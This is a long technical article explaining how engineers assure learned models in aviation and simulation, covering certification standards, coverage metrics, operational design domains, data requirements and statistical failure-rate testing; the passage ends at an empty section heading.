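# Assuring machine-learning models in safety-critical engineering and scientific computing

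## Why learned models need a different kind of assurance

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a mathematical model to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. Engineers now put such models into safety-critical systems such as aircraft, cars, reactors and medical devices, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Before anyone relies on such a system, its makers have to show with evidence that it is fit for its job. Engineers call this work assurance, and it has a strong record in the established industries. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

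The methods behind that record assume that people deliberately specified and wrote each part of the software. A learned component, meaning a trained model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs, does not fit this assumption because its behaviour comes from training on data. How much this matters depends on what the component does and when its errors take effect.

### A detector and a surrogate

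Pilots of light aircraft avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window and partly by receiving radio signals from other aircraft. Many gliders, and all birds and parachutists, send no signal. The Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne developed PilotEye to help pilots detect such traffic. A neural network searches images from a camera facing ahead, and the system alerts the pilot to any traffic it finds. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, reports that the system performs less well as visibility worsens. According to Aerospace Testing International, it can detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane, from 2 miles (3.2 km) away. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 120 knots each cover that distance in about 26 seconds. The detector's mistakes therefore affect a flight in progress, though there is a little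 time for the system to detect missed traffic in a later image or for the pilot to see it.

Engineers use a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation, during design, long before a part enters service. Suppose an engineer wants the lightest metal bracket whose peak stress stays below 300 megapascals (all figures here are invented). The full simulation takes six hours per design, so the engineer trains a surrogate on 500 simulated brackets and uses it to screen 100,000 candidates in a few minutes. The surrogate predicts 290 megapascals for the winning design, but the full simulation would have given 330. The search makes such errors more likely because it favours light designs whose stress the surrogate underestimates. Unless someone reruns the simulation on the winning design or tests a physical part, every bracket will be manufactured with the flaw, and no alarm in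 service will reveal it.

### Training, weights and generalisation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A network for images may have millions or billions of weights. Training needs a set of examples that pair an input with the right answer. For the detector, that is an image in which a person has drawn a box around each aircraft; for the surrogate, a bracket shape and the stress that the simulation computed for it. A loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer. With n examples, the training algorithm looks for weights w that make the average loss small:

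L(w) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for input xᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct answer. The algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower L, shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times. PilotEye's training ends in the laboratory. Its weights stay fixed in flight, and the same input always produces the same output, as Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA. Randomness is therefore not what makes the network difficult to assure.

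A low training loss does not show that a model will work on new inputs. A program that stored every training image with its label would have a loss of zero but could not label a new image. Engineers estimate generalisation, the model's performance on inputs outside its training set, using test data kept out of training. If the detector misses 200 of 10,000 test images that contain an aircraft (again invented numbers), its estimated miss rate is 2%. That estimate applies to images like those in the test set. The National Academies committee cites a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Test photographs from the same collection would have contained the same snow, so the classifier could have scored very well on them. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to train or test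 it. Statistical theory offers bounds on the loss for new inputs, but the National Academies committee notes that their assumptions do not hold in practice.

### Reliability, robustness, resilience and explainability

Reliability is the probability of correct performance over a stated time or number of demands, under stated conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when something perturbs the inputs. A system can have one without the other. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, classified a picture of a school bus correctly but labelled it "ostrich" after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Conversely, a detector that reports an empty sky for every image is perfectly robust but never detects anything.

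For a pilot, rain and sensor noise matter more than tampering. Kshirsagar reports in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* that noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts reduce accuracy by 18 to 41 percentage points across five benchmarks. The article is an overview, not an experiment, so this range is only a rough estimate.

Resilience is the whole system's ability to stay safe and recover when a component errs or hardware fails. The detector with the 2% miss rate can be part of a resilient system if a radio receiver and an attentive pilot back it up. A far better detector connected directly to an autopilot, with no cross-check, leaves the aircraft with little resilience because the autopilot would act on the first miss.

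Explainability, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines it, is the capacity to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a model produces its results. The definition appears in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American practice by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. An explainable model can still be inaccurate. A rule that flags every dark patch larger than twenty pixels is completely explainable, but it would raise false alarms for insects on the lens. Evidence for one of the four properties is therefore not evidence for another. For example, a map of the pixels that drove a detection doesn't show how often the detector misses.

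### Requirement, code and test in conventional software

Aviation authorities in North America and Europe accept DO-178C as the guidance for airborne software. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) summarizes the purpose of DO-178C as demonstrating that software implements its requirements "and nothing else". Much of the work goes into showing that the software does nothing beyond those requirements.

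Take the requirement that a warning shall sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. A programmer writes it as one conditional statement, and a reviewer can point from that statement to the sentence that justifies it, and back. Testers derive their test cases from the requirement and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, at one of three strengths:

- Statement coverage means that every statement ran. One test, with the gear up at 300 feet, achieves it.
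- Decision coverage means that the condition as a whole came out both true and false, which takes a second test.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that each part of the condition also changed the outcome on its own. That takes three tests: gear up at 300 feet (warning), gear down at 300 feet (silence), gear up at 2,000 feet (silence).

Engineers measure code coverage to find code that the requirements don't account for. Suppose the programmer left in a branch that silences the warning whenever a maintenance flag is on. No requirement mentions the flag, so no requirements-based test enters the branch, and coverage stays below 100%. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that such a gap points to a missing requirement or to behaviour that nobody specified.

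### Where the chain breaks

Engineers can still write top-level requirements for the detector, for instance that it shall find 98% of aircraft within 3 km in daylight. But they cannot write the next level down, which would define an aircraft in terms of pixels. The training examples replace that definition, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the intended behaviour as emerging implicitly from training rather than from "shall" statements. The examples are an incomplete specification because nobody can collect every possible image. The surrogate has less of this problem because engineers can run the simulation for any bracket they choose and get the right answer, as defined by the simulation's equations, though each run takes six hours.

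Slides by Collins Aerospace (2023) conclude that neither a learned model's layers, neurons and weights nor its individual lines of code represent design choices that anyone could trace to a requirement. A reviewer who picks one weight out of a million cannot name the requirement it serves, because nearly every weight contributes a little to nearly every output. Engineers can use conventional methods to verify the code that multiplies the weights, but the same code could detect aircraft or cats, depending on the weights.

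Structural coverage fails in a more misleading way because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can yield 100% coverage. A network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows, so the first test executes all of them. One photograph of an empty sky would fully cover an aircraft detector without testing whether it can recognize an aircraft.

Stricter coverage measures, such as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), do not work either. Some networks use a smooth function called tanh in each neuron, which involves no branching. Others use the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero, so every neuron has two cases and 1,000 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) combinations. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) therefore describes full MC/DC as trivial for tanh and intractable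 for ReLU.

Researchers have proposed coverage measures that count neurons instead of statements. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced criteria modelled on MC/DC that treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the preceding layer as its conditions. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) favours such criteria as candidates for certification because they resemble established ones. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* objects that a programmer's condition divides the inputs into meaningful cases, whereas nobody can enforce the meaning of a single neuron. This objection seems right. Code coverage became established because it exposed behaviour that nobody had asked for, but a classifier that treats snow as a sign of bears could score well on every neuron count and still have that fault.

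### Design assurance levels

In aviation, each software item is assigned a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have, and that level determines how much evidence is required, including code coverage. DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A and decision coverage at level B (*Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust*, 2024). Requirements are less strict at lower levels.

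| Level | Worst effect of failure | Code coverage | Learned component at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC | Runway alignment after touchdown (hypothetical research case) |
| B | Hazardous | Decision | |
| C | Major | Statement | PilotEye traffic detector |
| D | Minor | None | Collins adviser on cruising altitude |
| E | No safety effect | None | |

The runway case comes from *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), research sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The study assumed level A to stress-test its method. Real projects aim for lower levels. *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (AIN, 2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking level C and expected certification by the end of that year. Level C requires only statement coverage of the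 code, which a network achieves on its first image, so meeting this requirement gives a reviewer almost no information. EASA has said that it will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency's general rules for learned components were still a proposal in September 2026.

### Verification and validation in scientific computing

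The surrogate falls under a different tradition, which engineers who simulate airflow or stress developed largely apart from software certification. In this tradition, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. These programs compute approximate solutions on a grid. If theory predicts that the error shrinks with the square of the grid spacing, halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. A different result points to a bug or a grid that is still too coarse. Validation means checking that the equations describe reality, which requires measurements on real objects.

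Safety engineers use "verification" and "validation" in much the same way as computational scientists. They verify a system by checking it against its specification and validate it by checking that it suits its purpose. Machine-learning practitioners call the data they use to tune their models the "validation set", but this tuning is not validation in either field's sense. A surrogate model also adds another source of error, the difference between its output and the simulation's, and it has no grid that engineers could refine to estimate or reduce that error.

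### The National Academies' diagnosis

Software certification and scientific computing each supply part of what a learned component needs, but the National Academies committee concluded that no existing field supplies all of it. Safe integration requires "a new engineering discipline that draws from ML and systems engineering" (National Academies). This need arises because the machine-learning and safety communities have little contact and different methods, standards and cultures, a division the committee presented as its most important finding.

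In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers care about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the risk is high. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, added that safety engineers restrict the domain of use until they reach the required level of safety, whereas machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. These habits also affect the training data, which Dietterich said are often a by-product of ordinary business when they should be collected deliberately across the conditions in which the system will operate.

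The National Academies summary also compares 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a required error rate of 10⁻⁹ and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the gap. The 97.0% figure comes from a 2019 paper and counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. In aviation, 10⁻⁹ is a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An error rate per image cannot be compared directly with a failure probability per hour, particularly when a camera delivers many images a second and errors tend to occur in consecutive images. Still, no plausible conversion closes a gap of that size for a single component.

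Learned models need a different kind of assurance for two main reasons. They will always make errors, so the surrounding system has to allow for them. The evidence for a learned model also rests on the assumption that its training data include every kind of variation that will matter after deployment, and the National Academies committee found that nobody can check this beforehand.

One case suggests that existing procedures can cover more than this diagnosis implies. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA prefers to apply its current processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and on that basis agreed a means of compliance with Collins Aerospace for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at level D, the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the network replaces a conventional algorithm. Engineers can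 therefore compare the network with an exact reference, which they would not have for a camera-based detector. For harder cases, Paul and colleagues argue that analysing the model in isolation is not enough, and that the safety argument has to connect the model's data, accuracy and robustness to the hazards of the whole aircraft.

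## Specifying the task, the operating conditions and the data

Engineers connect a learned component to the hazards of the whole aircraft in five steps. They state the function, analyse the hazards, allocate a failure budget to the component, define its operational design domain (the range of conditions in which it has to work) and turn that domain into data requirements. Many teams already have a large collection of images before they begin these steps. If they start from the images, the domain they define will describe that collection and may not match the conditions the aircraft will fly in.

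### Stating the function

EASA and Daedalean studied a camera-based traffic detector together in 2020 and 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes using the detector either to advise the pilot through a display or to supply detections to a flight computer that acts on them with no pilot involved. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, a neural network draws a box around every aircraft it finds in a tile, and a conventional tracking program links boxes from successive images into tracks. The designers limited the neural network to single images because established methods can handle everything that depends on time.

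The statement of the function must also define failure. Suppose the pilot needs 15 seconds to see an intruder, decide and turn (all numbers in the detector example are invented). In that time, two aircraft closing at 240 knots cover one nautical mile, or 1.85 km. A hazardous miss is therefore an encounter in which the display shows no track by the time the intruder is 1.85 km away. If the network can first detect an aircraft at 3 km, it has about nine seconds, or nine images at one per second, to do so before the intruder reaches that distance.

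### Analysing the hazards

A hazard assessment takes each way the function can fail and grades the worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Cima and colleagues graded the two uses separately, with these results among others:

| Failure | Display advises pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, system reports the loss | Minor | Minor without a threat, Hazardous with one |
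| Detection lost without warning, no traffic on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection lost without warning, traffic on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

A network that overlooks an aircraft gives no warning, so an ordinary miss counts as an unannounced failure. In an encounter, having a pilot on board lowers the severity of a miss by one class, from Catastrophic to Hazardous. That reduction depends on the assessment's stated assumption that crews stay as alert to traffic as they would be without the system. The assumption is weak because a detector that works well for a hundred hours gives pilots a reason to look out less.

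The specification should also limit false alarms. Cima and colleagues graded spurious alerts below 300 feet as Major because they add to the crew's workload during take-off and landing. A 12-megapixel image fills at least 54 tiles, so at one image per second the network processes at least 194,400 tiles an hour. One false box in every 10,000 tiles would produce about 19 false detections an hour for the tracker to filter out.

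### Allocating a failure budget

Suppose the safety team allows 10⁻⁵ hazardous misses per flight hour, and the aircraft meets conflicting traffic 0.01 times per hour, or once in a hundred hours. If nothing else would prevent the collision, the allowance per encounter is

10⁻⁵ misses per hour ÷ 0.01 encounters per hour = 10⁻³ misses per encounter.

The detector is allowed to miss one encounter in a thousand. This figure covers the camera and the computer as well as the network. If a dirty lens and failed hardware account for 2 × 10⁻⁴, that leaves 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the network and its tracker. The next section discusses how many test encounters are needed to support a figure like 10⁻³ statistically.

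The assessment by Cima and colleagues gives severity classes but no rates, and the public version omits the fault tree that would have divided a rate among the components. The 10⁻⁵ rate therefore has to come from certification guidance for the type of aircraft. If the guidance set 10⁻⁷ instead, the permitted miss rate for the same traffic would be only 10⁻⁵ per encounter.

The severity classes also restrict when a team may divide by the encounter rate. In the autonomous aircraft, an unannounced loss of detection is Hazardous even when no other aircraft is nearby, because a single intruder would make it catastrophic. A camera that fails silently for an hour counts against the Hazardous budget whether or not another aircraft passes, so rare traffic does not justify a looser budget.

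Other barriers can relax the budget, but often by less than people expect. Suppose a radio receiver detects 99% of aircraft that transmit, but half of all encounters involve gliders or other traffic that doesn't transmit. Misses then matter in 0.005 + 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00505 encounters per hour, so the allowance only doubles, to about 2 × 10⁻³. The team cannot claim the pilot's eyesight as a further barrier, because the hazard assessment already relies on it to lower the severity class.

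The budget applies to encounters, but most test results for a network are reported per image. With a miss rate of 2% per image and independent misses, the chance of missing an intruder in all nine images would be 0.02⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If haze hides the intruder throughout one encounter in fifty, the chance is 0.02, twenty times the budget. Cima and colleagues expect such runs of errors where training data are sparse or the task is intrinsically harder. The requirement and the test data should therefore both be based on whole encounters.

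### Defining the operational design domain

EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component, whereas carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle. Cima and colleagues list the traffic detector's operating conditions as daytime visual flight, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with up to 30 degrees of pitch and 60 degrees of roll. These conditions describe the flight but leave out much of what the network must handle in an image, such as a white glider in front of a snowfield.

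A method from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) fills in the steps between the two domains. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, proceed as follows:

1. Describe the system from its users' point of view, with step-by-step scenarios that include some outside its intended conditions.
2. List the operating conditions of the whole system in a table, under scenery, environment and moving objects, and mark each as included or excluded.
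3. Split the system's functions until none can be split further, and mark those that a learned component performs.
4. Derive the component's own table. Engineers convert each relevant condition into something the component perceives, add the characteristics of its sensors, and search standards and existing datasets for conditions they have overlooked. Independent experts then review the result.
5. Use the table to choose the model's inputs, which in turn influence its architecture.

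The component's table has two extra columns, one for the expected distribution of each parameter and one for the sensor or other source that supplies the parameter.

The DLR team tried the method on networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. The team left absolute altitude out of the table for the vertical adviser, which needs only the height difference between the aircraft. For the horizontal adviser, Werner and colleagues list 16 attributes, whereas the domain from an earlier EASA research project on the same task has six. The earlier list doesn't mention the type of aircraft, so it would allow helicopters, and it leaves out how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice. The longer table also makes doubtful assumptions easy to find, such as a pilot reaction time of zero seconds and no GPS error.

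Werner and colleagues left the distribution column blank for every attribute that varies, to be completed once the data are in. This weakens the method. If engineers copy the distribution from the data they happen to collect, every dataset will be representative of itself. They should write down the expected distribution first, as in this simplified table for the detector:

| Parameter | Included, with expected share of encounters | Excluded | Source |
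|---|---|---|---|
| Light | High sun 55%, low sun behind the camera 25%, sun in the frame 5%, overcast 15% | Night, first hour after sunrise, last hour before sunset | Clock and position |
| Weather | Clear 75%, haze 20%, light rain 5% | Visibility under 5 km | Weather reports |
| Range | Five bands of 500 m from 0.5 to 3 km, 20% each | Beyond 3 km | GPS loggers in test aircraft |
| Background | Blue sky 30%, cloud 20%, fields and forest 30%, town 10%, water 5%, snow 5% | None | Terrain maps and images |

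### Checking combinations

The table has 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360 combinations of conditions. Six images could include every entry in every row and still leave 354 combinations empty. For instance, all the snow images might show a high sun, and nobody would learn how the detector performs with low sun over snow. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the DLR table has the same limitation. It gives the range of each parameter but cannot express a condition that links two of them.

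A companion study from DLR, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), counts the parameter combinations directly. It merges related parameters where possible, removes physically impossible combinations, divides the rest into bins and lists the bins that contain no data. In the detector's domain, a blue-sky background is impossible under full overcast, which removes 15 of the 360 combinations.

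The DLR team's own example is the vertical collision adviser. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can reach a level intruder's height within τ minutes only if their height difference is at most

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ).

A height difference of 100 feet counts as a near collision, and the domain ends at 1,500 feet. Ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit on height difference is 633 feet, and the method drops anything larger. Applying the limit and removing encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically reduced 192,000 combinations to 76,416. A dataset of 1.97 million rows filled only 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. The rows came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage, and the list of empty combinations shows which simulations to run next.

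Stefani and colleagues reduced the count from 55.3 million to 192,000 by holding the intruder's vertical speed fixed and ignoring the previous advice, although real intruders climb and descend. Removing diverging encounters is also questionable for a learned component, because a network that wrongly advised a climb in such an encounter could create the conflict that the analysis had ruled out. A single data point fills a bin, so full coverage would not show that the network behaves correctly in each region.

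### Checking representativeness

A dataset can fill every bin in the wrong proportions. It is representative if its proportions match those expected in service. In another study from the DLR group, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

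P(x) is the expected share of bin x, Q(x) is its share in the data, and D is zero when the two match in every bin. The detector is expected to encounter half its intruders against sky and half against the ground. If 90% of the test images show sky, D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The study proposes its own limits, treating values below 0.15 as good and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but EASA has set none.

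In the collision adviser's data, relative altitude filled 89.65% of its bins but clearly failed with a score of 1.04. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's height, whereas the target was a broad bell curve extending 2,800 feet above and below it. The target may be wrong, since Stefani and colleagues note that realistic encounters concentrate at small height differences. They recommend deriving targets from operational recordings where these exist, then from reference simulations, then from physical reasoning, and from expert judgement only as a last resort. Their own example relied on expert judgement and engineering assumptions.

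An earlier study by EASA and Collins Aerospace used the chi-squared test, which checks whether chance alone could explain the mismatch. The test statistic grows with the number of samples, so in a dataset of this size the test rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. Stefani and colleagues replaced the test with Cramér's V, defined as √(χ²/n) for n samples, and obtained a "good" score of 0.17 for relative altitude. That score looks wrong, because the V of 0.0013 they report for the time to closest approach implies a χ² of about 3.3 with 1.97 million rows. A χ² that small would easily pass a test with 100 bins, yet they report a rejection. The figures are consistent if the calculation also divided χ² by the 99 degrees of freedom. Relative altitude would then score about 1.7 under the stated formula and fail, which agrees with the divergence.

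This check covers one parameter at a time. Combinations are left to the coverage check, for which EASA anticipates in its guidance that every pair of parameters will be covered. Pairwise coverage for the detector takes at least 30 images, one for each pairing of the six backgrounds with the five range bands. Covering every full combination would take 360.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

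For a system with years of recordings, engineers can infer the domain from the data. The simplest way is to draw a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents around all the recorded points. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), also from DLR, show that this is risky in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They removed a region from the collision adviser's data and tested whether each method would admit points from it. The hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of the points in that region. Their own method surrounds each recorded point with a small bell-shaped zone and accepts an input only where the zones add up to a high enough value. It wrongly admitted 4.2%, or 0.55% after they also supplied examples from the excluded region.

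The method produces a narrow domain. At the chosen threshold, it recognised only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical adviser and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the known domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows where data are dense, and that dense regions can include unsafe conditions. Recordings are therefore better for finding gaps in an expert's table than for replacing it. A later section covers the separate task of detecting inputs outside the domain during flight.

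### Turning the domain into data requirements

The National Academies committee recommends setting the amount and properties of the training data for each scenario. Engineers first collect a trial set and plot a learning curve, which shows how errors fall as the data grow. Suppose the detector misses 4% of aircraft images after training on 10,000 images, 2.8% after 20,000 and 2% after 40,000. The miss rate halves each time the data quadruple, so reaching 0.1% would take 16 million images, 400 times the largest set so far. It may be cheaper to improve the tracker or add a sensor. The committee also wants a separate team to write its own data requirements for verification and collect the data, because two teams are less likely to overlook the same condition.

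The surrogate model for brackets needs its own specification, with ranges for dimensions, materials and loads and a limit on the stress error. Six parameters in three bins each give 729 combinations, so the 500 simulations in the training set cannot cover them all. The expected distribution is also harder to state, because the search for the lightest bracket concentrates on thin designs near the stress limit. Test designs spread evenly across the domain would provide little evidence of accuracy there, so the engineer should run extra simulations in the region where the search ends.

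### Rare conditions

Training reduces the average error, so a model tends to do worst in conditions it rarely meets. The detector's average can hide this:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Misses per encounter | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky behind the intruder | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.00010 |
| Ground behind, except low sun over snow | 49% | 0.0008 | 0.00039 |
| Low sun over snow | 1% | 0.05 | 0.00050 |

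The average is just under 10⁻³, so the detector meets its budget, but 1% of encounters account for half of that budget. If an operator flies in the Alps in winter and that share rises to 3%, the average doubles to about 2 × 10⁻³. In service, this fault appears as misses that cluster by season or region. Engineers can find it earlier if they report results for each condition and collect far more snow images than a representative sample would contain. To estimate the average from a sample with these extra images, they have to weight each condition's result by its expected share of encounters, as the table does.

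### Label errors

If an aircraft in the training images has no bounding box, the network learns to treat similar aircraft as background. If an aircraft in the test images has no box and the detector misses it, the miss isn't counted. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that occupies one pixel of a 12-megapixel image, which a human annotator could easily overlook. Suppose 10,000 aircraft appear in the test images, annotators overlook the faintest 100, and the detector misses 90 of those and 10 of the rest. The measured miss rate is 10 in 9,900, or about 0.1%, while the true rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%.

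Label errors show up as disagreements between annotators and as "false alarms" that turn out to be real aircraft. GPS loggers carried by the intruder aircraft in test flights reveal those that both the annotators and the detector missed. For the surrogate, the equivalent of a label error is a simulation that stopped before converging, which shows up as a stress value far from those of nearly identical brackets.

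### Synthetic data

Engineers use simulated images for dangerous or rare encounters because nobody can stage hundreds of near-collisions. A network trained on these images may learn features of the simulator, such as edges sharper than any real lens would produce. Tests on images from the same simulator won't reveal this fault. Engineers can detect it by recreating real flights in simulation and comparing the results, because the network will find the simulated aircraft but miss the real one. They therefore have to reserve some real images of each important condition for testing, even where simulation supplies most of the training data.

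### Data leakage

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during development, so the test no longer measures performance on new inputs. This happens easily with video. Suppose a team records 200 flights at one image per second and assigns 20% of the images to the test set at random. For 96% of the test images, the image taken a second earlier or later is in the training set, so the network can score well by memorizing that flight. Leakage can also occur when a team tries many models on the test set and keeps the best one.

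Leakage shows up as an excellent test score followed by much worse results on the next flight. A team can check for it by assigning whole flights to either training or testing and repeating the experiment. If the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 3%, the first figure was low because of how the data was split. For the surrogate, the team should keep all variants of a bracket design in the same set.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gathered reviews from many fields that had found leakage and related errors in published work. The reviews identified such errors in all 62 radiology papers examined, all 17 on satellite imaging, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and 3 of 9 on IT operations. Because the survey included only reviews that had found problems, the counts show that the errors occur in many disciplines but cannot be used to estimate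 how common they are in science as a whole.

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues followed the survey in 2024 with REFORMS, a checklist for machine-learning studies that includes questions on how researchers kept training and test data separate. In its guidance for aviation, EASA now expects evidence that the datasets are independent. Stefani and colleagues' method for assessing representativeness assumes this independence without checking it, so a dataset could pass every test of coverage and distribution even if the same flight appeared in both the training and test sets.

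## Estimating how often the model will fail

The detector's safety budget allows it to miss one encounter in a thousand. Engineers can check whether it meets that limit once they have test encounters that represent real flying and come from flights not used in the training data. The numbers for the detector and the surrogate are again invented.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the detector misses each encounter with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. It then completes n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

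(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Conversely, n encounters without a miss give an upper limit on p of about 3/n. For a limit of 10⁻³, the exact formula gives 2,995 encounters.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the detector meets the limit, which also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

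The aircraft meets conflicting traffic once every 100 flight hours, so 2,995 natural encounters would take 299,500 hours. Most of the encounters therefore have to be staged or simulated. For the bracket surrogate, an engineer can show that the stress error exceeds its limit in fewer than 5% of designs by checking 59 designs against the full simulation and finding no error above the limit. At six hours each, these checks take 354 hours. Showing that the error exceeds its limit in fewer than 0.1% of designs would take about two years on one computer.

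A detector also needs a true miss rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ or lower.

### When the test finds a failure

A test plan can allow for one miss. The chance that a detector at the limit has no more than one miss must then be at most 5%:

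(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For p = 10⁻³, this takes 4,742 encounters, 58% more than a test that allows no misses. Allowing two misses takes 6,294.

The team has to choose the number of test encounters before it starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 encounters without a miss, sees one miss and extends the test to 4,742. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, with a combined probability of 7.6%, so the confidence is 92.4% instead of 95%. If engineers retrain the network to correct the miss, they have a different model and the count restarts from zero.

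### Why testing alone cannot establish 10⁻⁹ failures per hour

Showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. The target is not too strict, because even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

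In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined three possible ways around the arithmetic and rejected them all.

One way to estimate a program's failure rate is to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

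Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing, but one that receives ten inputs a second, such as a flight control system, needs 1.14 million years.

The last approach is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail on the same run. If the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 10¹² runs. But to show independence, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Shared training images are an obvious reason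 to expect neural networks to fail together too.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a related result by asking how long a system will keep working after t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure give only an even chance of another thousand without failure. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer needs a billion failure-free hours of evidence or a very strong belief from another source.

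DO-178C's predecessors dealt with the problem by prescribing development practices for software instead of setting a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice does not show that software meets the required rate. They proposed designing systems so that software never needs such a low rate, and cited British nuclear guidance that let designers assume no better than 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they denied having set a universal numerical limit, because the rate that testing can support depends on the system and the budget. Testing can feasibly demonstrate the detector's rate of 10⁻³ failures per encounter. If the guidance for the aircraft required 10⁻⁵, the test would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure.

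### Why video images are not independent trials

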